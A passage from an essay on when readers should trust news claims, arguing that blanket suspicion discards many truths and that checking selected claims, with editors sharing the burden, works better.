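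Readers know that newspapers make mistakes, but few conclude that newspapers are useless. Cyca once edited a story that misstated the size of a protected area because the official press release was wrong. In a post on the Cambridge University Press blog, a philosopher describes students who insisted that they shouldn't believe what they read in newspapers. The philosopher asked whether they doubted that the city council had met on the stated date or that a defendant had pleaded not guilty, and pointed out how much there was to believe in the sports pages and obituaries.

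The objection is more persuasive for some kinds of content. A direct quotation on a site that publishes dozens of AI-assisted rewrites a day deserves real doubt, because the share of unchecked items there could be very high. Blanket distrust misses this difference because it lowers belief in the council meeting as much as in the quotation.

### The cost of suspicion

Suspicion can also lead a reader to reject more true claims than false ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 newspaper claims are false. A reader who rejects all 1,000 avoids ten errors but misses 990 truths. If she rejects only claims with a warning sign, and such signs accompany half of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, she avoids five errors but misses about 50 truths, which is still a poor result.

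If she checks the 55 claims instead of rejecting them, she drops the five false ones and keeps the true ones. She doesn't have to stop believing the claims in the meantime if Woodard is right that people can rationally check what they already know. Checking then takes time but doesn't make her give up any true beliefs. She can save most of that time by checking only the claims she intends to repeat or act on.

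Checking can also burden other people. Edwards regretted having to treat new writers with so much suspicion, and McGraw decided not to argue with her client over what she considered a minor job. An editor can reduce this burden by asking every contributor for sources and notes, so that nobody is singled out. Readers can also share the work of checking. Iris posted her question publicly under the reporter's post, so anyone who saw it could benefit from her search without repeating it.
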